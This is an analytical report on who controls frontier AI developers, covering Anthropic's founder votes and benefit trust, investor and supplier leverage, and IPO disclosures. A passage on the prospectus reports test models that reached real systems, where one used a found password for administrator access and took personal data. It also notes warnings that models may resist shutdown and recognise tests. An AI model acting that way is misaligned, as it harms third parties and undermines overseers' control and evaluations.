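Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over Class F. For a typical founder, the remaining 2% would be about 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offering price. Three founders who each kept only that minimum would own about 0.1% of Anthropic, and any two of them could cast 50.1% of the votes. This is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that the founders are planning for it.

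Giving away 80% would leave the founders with a small stake, which can make a controller either more careful or more reckless. If a mistake cost shareholders $10 billion, the founders would bear about $1.3 billion of it today and about $250 million after the gift, although they might also care about the losses to their chosen charities. Until they transfer the pledged shares, the founders keep the votes, wealth and incentives that go with owning 13%.

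### The trust since 2023

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that directors without a financial reason to hurry would eventually be in the majority. The company chose the first five trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, so their fellow trustees can decline to reappoint them. Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, explain that it exists to serve a purpose and has no particular beneficiaries. That purpose matches the one in the company's charter, which is to combine profit with developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

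The trustees aren't completely separate from the company they supervise. They must consult its directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, but Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information. If the trustees neglect their purpose, only the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of the shares for long enough can take them to court, not the members of the public whom the trust is supposed to help.

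At first the trust could elect one director out of five, a number that was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. The trust moved slowly, appointing Kreps, who ran a software company, in May 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. When Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority. Kingston, who teaches business ethics, points out that Anthropic had promised this by September 2027, so it was well ahead of schedule. But the majority lasted only until Kreps resigned the following month. By the time of loops's post in October, the trust's appointees had made up half of the sitting directors for about five months, although the trust could have restored its majority at any time.

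On 24 February, seven weeks before the trust's appointees first became a majority of the board, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous training. The change therefore doesn't show what a board with a majority from the trust would have allowed. But the trust's earlier appointees didn't prevent it, and there is no public sign that they tried.

The trust has also had trouble keeping its seats filled. By summer 2026 it was down to three trustees, according to Kingston. The former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, after which four of the five seats were filled. The other trustees are the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

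Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, was another of the five but left within a year. Anthropic says the trustees should bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover most of that list, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Governance skills may be enough for many of the trust's jobs, such as noticing that a chief executive is misleading the board. But trustees who had to judge whether a particular model was too dangerous to train would depend heavily on what the company's own staff told them.

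### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Stockholders could overrule the trust from the start. Morley and colleagues described three ways to change its powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree to one. A large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last method a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. They said the required majority would grow as AI became more powerful, but didn't give the percentages.

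An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, focused on this provision and argued that Anthropic hadn't publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter approve of the same provision. According to Fortune (2026), they consider Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. The two sides agree about how the trust worked, but Fried and Reiter worry mainly that unaccountable directors will waste investors' money, while the critique focuses on the risk that investors will override safety.

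In early October, loops looked for the override in Anthropic's charter and didn't find it. The charter let the company turn the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trustees agreed. He inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. A separate voting agreement was also private, and loops suggested that it might limit whom the trust could appoint. He expected Anthropic to amend the charter again at the listing, and thought it might publish the agreements then.

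After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. His summary doesn't give the size of the vote required, and press accounts don't settle it. Financial Express and NDTV Profit describe the employees' Class E shares as voting on limited matters, while Business Standard, citing The Information, described them as a tie-breaker on some issues. The override probably exists, but the evidence for it is one careful reader's summary, and the vote it requires is unconfirmed.

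If a simple majority of general votes were enough for an override, the founders could use their 50.1% and wouldn't need the employees. So either the override takes more than a simple majority, or Class E has to approve it separately. If it takes a larger majority of general votes, the founders' 61% would be between five and six percentage points short of two-thirds and about 14 short of three-quarters, and employees would have to help make up the difference. If Class E has to approve it separately, the employees could stop the founders by refusing.

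Under either rule, the employees would matter most in a crisis. Suppose the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, filled the empty seat, and had their four directors dismiss him. The trust could act first, because a board can meet within days and a shareholder vote usually takes weeks. The founders and employees could then vote to strip the trust of its powers and restore him. OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave for Microsoft, whereas Anthropic's staff could use their votes.

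It's hard to imagine most employees siding with the trustees. The founders include the chief executive, the president, and the heads of computing, science and model architecture. Employees work for them, and many own shares that would lose value in a long fight. The trustees would need to quickly persuade a large part of the staff that the founders were in the wrong. That isn't impossible, particularly at a company that recruits people who worry about AI, and the trustees might manage it if they could expose real misconduct. But they would probably lose if their only complaint was that the company was moving too fast.

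### Whom the founders' share protects against

Anthropic told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that the structure might lead to decisions that hurt the share price. It argues that developing AI responsibly will sometimes cost money, and that ordinary shareholders would punish managers for it. As evidence that it makes such choices, the company cites its decision not to build image and video generators, which it says saved computing power for research and safety. It had also limited access to its cybersecurity model Mythos.

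Anthropic's decisions about image generators and Mythos weren't purely sacrifices, because a company short of computing power has commercial reasons to concentrate on its best products. Anthropic also made them before the founders had any extra votes. The decisions suggest that the founders are willing to turn down money, but they don't show that the founders need 50.1% of the votes to do so.

The trust already protected Anthropic's board from an ordinary takeover, because shareholders can't elect most of the directors. Class F adds less protection against outside investors than its size suggests. It lets the founders fill three seats and defeat shareholder proposals. It may also protect the trust. If the old failsafe still counts general votes, outside investors can no longer reach a supermajority without the founders.

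Class F does not protect the trust from the founders, and if Mowshowitz is right, it makes them the main threat to the trust's power. Anthropic created the trust so that people with no financial interest could overrule executives and investors. The new share classes appear to let the executives, with employees' help, overrule those people. People who trust the founders more than the trustees will see this as an improvement, but it should worry those who supported the trust because founders can change or be wrong.

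*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that a small group's judgements about safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years, and that neither buying shares nor paying for a subscription gives anyone much say in them. The Straits Times gives an example of what can go wrong when controllers are free to ignore shareholders. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who had raised the subject at its annual meetings. Shareholders don't always seek higher profits at the public's expense, and they are sometimes the first people with formal standing to complain about a harm. Anthropic's founders, like Meta's controllers, can vote them down.

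Some differences favor Anthropic. Power is spread over seven founders, four of whom must agree before Class F can pass or block anything on their behalf. The trust can also put people on the board whom the founders didn't choose. But the seven left OpenAI together in 2020, and some have known each other for more than a decade. Such a group may be less likely to act out of one person's vanity, and also less likely to notice a mistake that all its members share.

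Anthropic's own explanations suggest that shareholders weren't the main obstacle to caution. When it dropped its promise to pause, it had no public shareholders, and an executive blamed competitors. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus makes slowing down conditional on the rest of the industry doing the same, and presents AI systems that help to build their successors as something Anthropic must achieve or lose to its rivals. The founders' extra votes would help them if investors objected to an industry-wide slowdown that had already been agreed, but wouldn't reduce what Anthropic would lose by slowing down alone.

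## How much influence do large investors and suppliers have without votes?

Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than its seven co-founders combined, but neither company can vote for a director. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, yet the OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board. These companies have influence through contracts, money and computing power. The three investors have affected what the developers sell, which clouds the developers sell through and how much revenue they need. There is much less evidence that the investors have affected a decision about whether a model was safe.

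### Influence by contract

Investors often negotiate consent rights, which let them block particular steps such as a merger or a change of legal form. An investor can't use these rights to force a company to act, but it can demand something in return for its consent. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to its 2025 restructuring, and the two negotiated for months. An investor may also send an observer, who attends board meetings without voting. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI after the crisis of November 2023 but gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

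Other rights concern the product. An investor with an exclusive licence can stop the developer from selling through a competitor. An investor with a share of revenue gets paid even if the developer makes a loss. Some investments come partly as cloud credits, which the developer can spend only on the investor's cloud services. The investor gets that money back as sales, and the developer's engineers build their software around the investor's chips.

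Developers also need computing power every day to train models and serve customers. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A supplier that withheld chips or data centres could therefore hurt a developer faster than any shareholder vote could.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

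For years Microsoft had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's models, along with a licence to its technology and a share of its revenue. These rights didn't cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system. The clause kept the most powerful technology out of an ordinary commercial licence and gave OpenAI something to threaten Microsoft with.

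The companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The table is based on Microsoft's announcements (2025, 2026), and on press reports for the percentages and the end of research transfers.

| Subject | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Runs to 2032 and includes models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Runs to 2032; not exclusive |
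| Selling through other clouds | Not allowed for models that customers' software calls directly (the API) | Allowed, but products normally launch first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | 20% until 2030, up to a total cap, however far the technology advances |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models on Azure | None |
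| Confidential research methods | Microsoft has access until 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if that is sooner | OpenAI is ending transfers that Microsoft doesn't need for its products |

In the first rewrite, Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI also accepted that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The rewrite extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, which removed most of the old clause's protection. The companies scrapped the rest in 2026.

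The second rewrite followed a dispute over whether OpenAI could sell its products on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft feared that this would break its contract with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Amazon had agreed in February to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft considered suing, as the Financial Times reported in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). Instead it gave up exclusivity in exchange for payments that no longer depended on how AGI was defined.

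Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder, didn't keep OpenAI on one cloud, even with an exclusive contract and the possibility of a lawsuit. But OpenAI had to make concessions to use other clouds. The public also had an interest in the AGI clause, the one term that might have kept the most powerful systems out of Microsoft's hands, and the two companies negotiated it away between themselves.

Microsoft depends heavily on OpenAI as well, which makes it difficult for Microsoft to threaten OpenAI. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it $6 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). One analysis, reported by Corden (2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*), attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

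### Amazon and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic after its listing and Google 13.7%, according to an amended prospectus from two days before trading began, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the $83 offering price, those stakes were worth about $160 billion and $150 billion. Earlier estimates of around 9% or less used a larger total that included shares Anthropic had promised but not yet issued.

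Amazon would own 23.8% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Its agreement limits it to 12%, presumably also measured against the total after conversion, and Google's limit is 14.99%. Each company can waive its own limit, but Amazon chose not to. Both hold nonvoting Class N shares, so waiving the limit would have given Amazon more of the profits but no votes. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor a board observer, and Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025 that Google had neither.

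Amazon and Google have each made part of their investment in Anthropic conditional. Amazon had invested about $18 billion by October and promised up to $15 billion more, in instalments of $5 billion linked to milestones for computing capacity. Google had invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that these targets concern revenue, but Anthropic blacked out the figures. Delaying a release for safety could in principle make Anthropic miss a target. Still, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to miss one.

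Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and could favor their own models.

### $895 billion of promises

By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The table lists some of the largest commitments. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculated one year of each as a share of the supplier's revenue.

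| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | One year of it, as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 2.1% |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | 4.1% |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | 39% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | 63% |

Losing Anthropic as a customer would badly hurt Broadcom and SpaceX. The three cloud companies would be little affected by losing its payments, but Amazon and Google also have investments in Anthropic that could lose value. If Anthropic lost a tenth of its value, Amazon would lose about $16 billion on its Anthropic shares alone, more than Anthropic has to spend with Amazon in an average year.

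Most of these contracts bind Anthropic whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About $69.8 billion falls due within a year. If Anthropic stopped selling its models for three months, it would forgo about $17 billion of revenue at the third-quarter rate and would still owe about $17 billion in bills. It has enough cash to survive such a pause, but its managers would have a strong reason to avoid one even if no supplier made a demand.

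The debts add to this pressure. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on chips. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic repaid nothing for five years, every $1 billion would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and about $1.9 billion at 13%.

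Long contracts do change, however. Corey Quinn, an economist who specialises in cloud spending, told Mint that the companies would almost certainly renegotiate Anthropic's ten-year agreement with Amazon before it ended. In a renegotiation, suppliers could ask for something other than money, and so could Anthropic if it had better offers elsewhere.

At Anthropic's listing, the suppliers AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $26 billion of shares, only about 2.4% of the company at the offering price. Nvidia had already invested $10 billion and Microsoft $5 billion in Anthropic's February funding round, giving them stakes of 2.6% and 1.3% at the time, according to the commentator M.G. Siegler. Nvidia also agreed that month to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have often been short of chips, so Nvidia's decisions about who gets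 them first probably matter more than these stakes.

Outsiders can't easily follow these dealings. A prospectus has sections for dealings with major shareholders, but Anthropic defined those shareholders by their votes, so the sections don't cover those with Amazon and Google, which hold non-voting stock. Alphabet's filings refer to Anthropic as "a private company", as Cape Fear Advisors noted.

### Renting from Elon Musk

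In May 2026 SpaceX began renting its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceX's subsidiary xAI. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm. Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause.

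Musk may not need a reason to take the capacity back, because either company can cancel the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. SpaceX would lose a great deal of revenue, but no other shareholder could stop Musk from accepting that loss to hurt a rival or make a point.

Anthropic could look for computing power elsewhere, but that would be expensive. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. That expense and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations were the main reasons it made an operating loss.

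### Gulf funds and SoftBank

Several governments have invested in American developers through sovereign wealth funds, which manage a state's money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also helped found Stargate, a data-centre venture with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, and reportedly committed about $7 billion to it. GIC, one of Singapore's funds, named MGX and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, among the significant investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round, but did not say how much each invested. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026.

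None of these funds is publicly known to have a right to choose directors or approve releases. Their influence is more likely to come from the next funding round. In a memo to staff that Wired reported in July 2025, Dario Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf states soft power over Anthropic. He also thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without their money. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors in 2024 on national security grounds, according to CNBC, but Qatar's sovereign fund joined its funding round in September 2025.

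SoftBank has much more money in OpenAI than any Gulf fund is publicly known to have. In March 2025 it agreed to provide up to $40 billion, about a quarter of it from co-investors, and in February 2026 it promised another $30 billion. It could have cut the first investment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. SoftBank paid even though the attorneys general had kept the non-profit in control. The threat of losing $20 billion helped change OpenAI's legal form, but not who controlled the company.

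### What competition authorities found

Competition authorities have read contracts that the public can't see. A January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue. To varying degrees, they also had rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services, and the investors could see sensitive technical and business information.

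The FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and for other companies to get computing power and engineers. The study didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman three days later, supported publishing it but dissented in part.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether large investors in Anthropic and OpenAI had acquired "material influence", the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises. In September 2024 it dropped its review of Amazon because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply. That November it decided that Google hadn't acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but hadn't gone on to gain control of its policy.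 The CMA therefore couldn't investigate further, but it said this didn't rule out competition concerns. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI.

In its search monopoly case against Google, the US Justice Department proposed making the company sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025.

The authorities looked at Anthropic's partnerships when those partnerships were much smaller. Google had invested a little over $3 billion in Anthropic by early 2025, compared with about $23 billion by October 2026. Merger law also covers only whether one company has gained control or influence over another in a way that could harm competition. A supplier that pushed a developer to release models sooner might not harm competition.

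### Has dependence changed what developers do?

Large investors and suppliers have changed business decisions without votes. OpenAI altered its legal form partly to keep SoftBank's money, and gave up the AGI clause while trying to get out of an exclusive contract. Its planned $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, a coding company, collapsed in 2025, partly because Microsoft's licence would have covered Windsurf's technology, according to press reports.

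The clearest case of influence over a model's release involved the government. On 12 June 2026 US officials ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its model Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5, citing a way around Fable's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, according to GeekWire. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised security concerns with senior officials that week, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Anthropic had earlier refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

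Amazon's turn to the White House suggests that it couldn't stop the release through its investment or its data centres. Other companies raised concerns too, so a company didn't need to own part of Anthropic to be heard, though being one of its main distributors may have helped Amazon. Jassy's motives aren't public. Amazon sells competing models, but it also stood to lose money on its stake and on sales of Claude.

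Other evidence suggests that developers can resist such pressure. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while the dispute threatened its investors' own military business, and Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite its large computing bills. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a month-long pause in training, according to a headline in Hindustan Times. These decisions don't show how many cautious choices computing bills prevented, since a company is unlikely to announce a pause it considered and rejected.

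Suppliers that are also investors have good reason not to threaten the developers they supply. Google has promised to cover $19 billion of Anthropic's rent on a Kentucky data centre if Anthropic becomes insolvent. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt behind another chip lease. Cutting Anthropic off could cost either company far more than it gained. This helps Anthropic survive but doesn't necessarily protect the public, because Google would lose money not only if Anthropic collapsed but also if it decided to grow more slowly.

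## What does a stock market listing change for investors and the public?

When a frontier developer lists, anyone can buy its shares, and the company has to publish far more about its finances. At SpaceX and Anthropic, shareholders who buy in have little say because insiders hold most of the votes. But a listed company's ability to raise money and reward its staff depends on its share price, so investors who can't outvote the founders may still influence them.

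### The terms of the 2026 offerings

SpaceX and Anthropic made the two largest IPOs on record. The table combines figures from The Tech Portal with first-day prices for both companies from *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | $135 | $83 |
| Amount raised, including extra shares the banks sold | $85.7 billion | $93.5 billion |
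| Value of the company at that price | About $1.77 trillion | About $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with shares promised but not yet issued |
| Part of the company sold | About 5% | About 8% |
| First trade | $150 | $111.50 |
| Rise by the end of the first day | 19% | 17% |

Banks that run an IPO can usually sell some extra shares once trading starts. Anthropic's banks did this and raised about $12 billion more, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). The $119.5 billion total includes $26 billion that suppliers paid for shares in a private sale at the same price. Nearly all of the money went to the company. Hindustan Times reported that about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the original offering were new. The seven co-founders sold the rest, each receiving about $280 million before fees.

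Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). If they bought the full 20%, they hold about 1.5% of the company and an even smaller share of the general votes.

Existing shareholders normally promise not to sell for a while after a listing, so that a flood of shares doesn't push down the price. Most of Anthropic's must wait up to 180 days, and the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% must wait up to a year. But holders of about 3.6 billion shares, more than a quarter of the company, can sell earlier, and staff other than the founders could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* put the number of shares freed that day at up to 315 million, with up to 303 million more on 15 December.

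Anthropic's share price has swung widely. It fell below $83 on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. On 4 December it reached $124.08, a record, according to Yicai's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). That took Anthropic's market value from about $1 trillion to $1.65 trillion in nine days. Analysts' valuations differ even more. The research firm New Constructs said in October that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, while Melius Research set a two-year price target of $155 a share, which would make it worth about $2 trillion.

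OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus in June, but in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He told *Fortune* that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI's makers were moving irresponsibly. Altman said OpenAI felt no pressure and would list when the business was ready and the mood of society allowed it. Garfinkle took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present concerns. Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, and their chance to sell on an exchange now looks distant.

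Altman's reason may be sincere, but the delay also keeps OpenAI's accounts and contracts private. Even if the company does list, the public might see little until shortly beforehand. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft, but published the full document on 26 October, less than four weeks before trading began. The SEC requires only 15 days between the public filing and the start of marketing, and Anthropic set its first price range 15 days after publishing.

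### What a listed company must disclose

A private American company can raise billions from professional investors without publishing its accounts. Once it lists, it must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, and its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify them. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has supported letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Listed companies must also report some events within four business days, including major contracts outside their ordinary business and the departure of a director or chief executive.

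These rules leave out a lot. If OpenAI had been listed in November 2023, it would have had to report that Altman had left, but not why. The rule for directors is stricter, because if one resigns over a disagreement, the company must describe it. This rule leads companies to make statements like SpaceX's that Donald Harrison had left its board without a disagreement.

Companies also face lawsuits over false statements. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove that anyone lied on purpose. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't. For speeches and later reports, investors generally have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it.

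Section 11 damages can't exceed the fall from the offering price, so investors who paid more than that price can't recover their full loss under it. If someone bought Anthropic at $111.50 on the first morning and sold at $74 the next week, after news of an error in the prospectus, they would lose $37.50 a share but could recover at most $9, the difference between the $83 offering price and the sale price.

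In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court added that buyers must show their own shares came from the offering the prospectus described. This could be hard for people who bought Anthropic shares on the exchange, because staff could sell older shares there from the first day and buyers can't easily tell which kind they got. People who bought directly from the banks don't have this difficulty.

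The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate. SEC staff review a draft and ask questions to check that it tells investors what they need to know, but they have no mandate to decide whether a model is safe.

### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

The public learned most about Anthropic's finances. Quarterly revenue grew 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, down from 144% the quarter before, according to Dina (2026) in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss in the third. Its net loss for nine months was $104 billion, but most of that was not money spent. Anthropic had borrowed by issuing notes that lenders could exchange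 for shares, and as the shares rose in value, accounting rules made it record the notes as a larger debt. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion.

Readers could also see how much Anthropic had promised to pay its suppliers, and judge for the first time whether the company could afford to slow down. This may be the most useful thing the listing has given the public, because a private company can say it would pause if necessary without anyone knowing what bills it would have to pay during the pause.

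Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the start of training on a new base model for more than a month. It wanted to better protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

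It also gave new details about four models that had reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving the internet connection on. While working on a task it couldn't solve, an early version of one model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. There it obtained more passwords, changed settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight. Anthropic had announced three of the incidents in July and a fourth in September, although Hindustan Times described them as previously undisclosed.

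The warnings about AI itself got the most attention. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown. According to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, it also said that its models' ability to recognise a test significantly limits its safety assessments. Specialists already knew this from Anthropic's technical reports. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company also acknowledged that AI systems helping to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

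Wang and Soni counted about 80 pages of risks in the September draft, out of 261 in the main body, compared with about 38 out of 277 in SpaceX's. But companies have a legal reason to list many risks, because a company that has warned investors about something is harder to sue when it happens. Jay Ritter, the finance professor, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. These lists rarely give probabilities. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing humans within a decade at more than 10%, which is more informative than several pages of things that "could" occur.

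Mowshowitz thought the same document played down the danger. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most failures of AI to do what people intend as ordinary engineering problems, and understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The journalists and Mowshowitz were using different standards. The warnings were extraordinary for a prospectus but rather mild for a company whose founders say they fear catastrophe.

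### What investors still can't see

The draft didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Earlier in September, the company had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. One week chosen by the company is limited evidence, and Anthropic doesn't have to report this figure every quarter, as it would revenue.

Test results are a larger gap in disclosure. Securities law mainly covers material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so most of the harm from a catastrophe would hardly affect this calculation.

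Listed companies don't have to disclose every material fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main antifraud rule only if it made a statement misleading. If a developer discovered during testing that an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon, it could often say nothing to investors without breaking that rule, provided the discovery didn't contradict claims it had made.

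Since December 2023, listed companies have also had to report material cybersecurity incidents within four business days of deciding they are material. But the SEC's definition concerns threats to the company's own systems and information, so a developer whose model breaks into someone else's computers, as Anthropic's did, might not have to report the incident under this rule.

A stock market listing does not guarantee that a company will publish safety information promptly. Google has been listed since 2004, but it published the safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, after people had complained. Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which was listed then, usually published much longer documents on the day of release, though they did so voluntarily and could have stopped.

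It's even harder to find out how companies use their models internally. The public might want to know whether an AI system that customers can't buy is already writing most of its successor's code. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to send its emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use, but the office doesn't have to publish the summaries.

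### Votes on AI at the listed companies

Investors who want more information can ask for it in a shareholder proposal. Under the SEC's rule, someone who has held at least $25,000 of voting shares for a year can put a proposal on the company's ballot, and smaller holdings qualify after two or three years. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the listing will qualify in November 2027 at the earliest.

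| Meeting | What the proposal requested | Votes in favor | Rough support without the founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | About 10% | About 11% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% | About half |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 18% | About half |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on the data it uses to train AI | About 36% | No controlling founder |
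| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on the data it uses to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |

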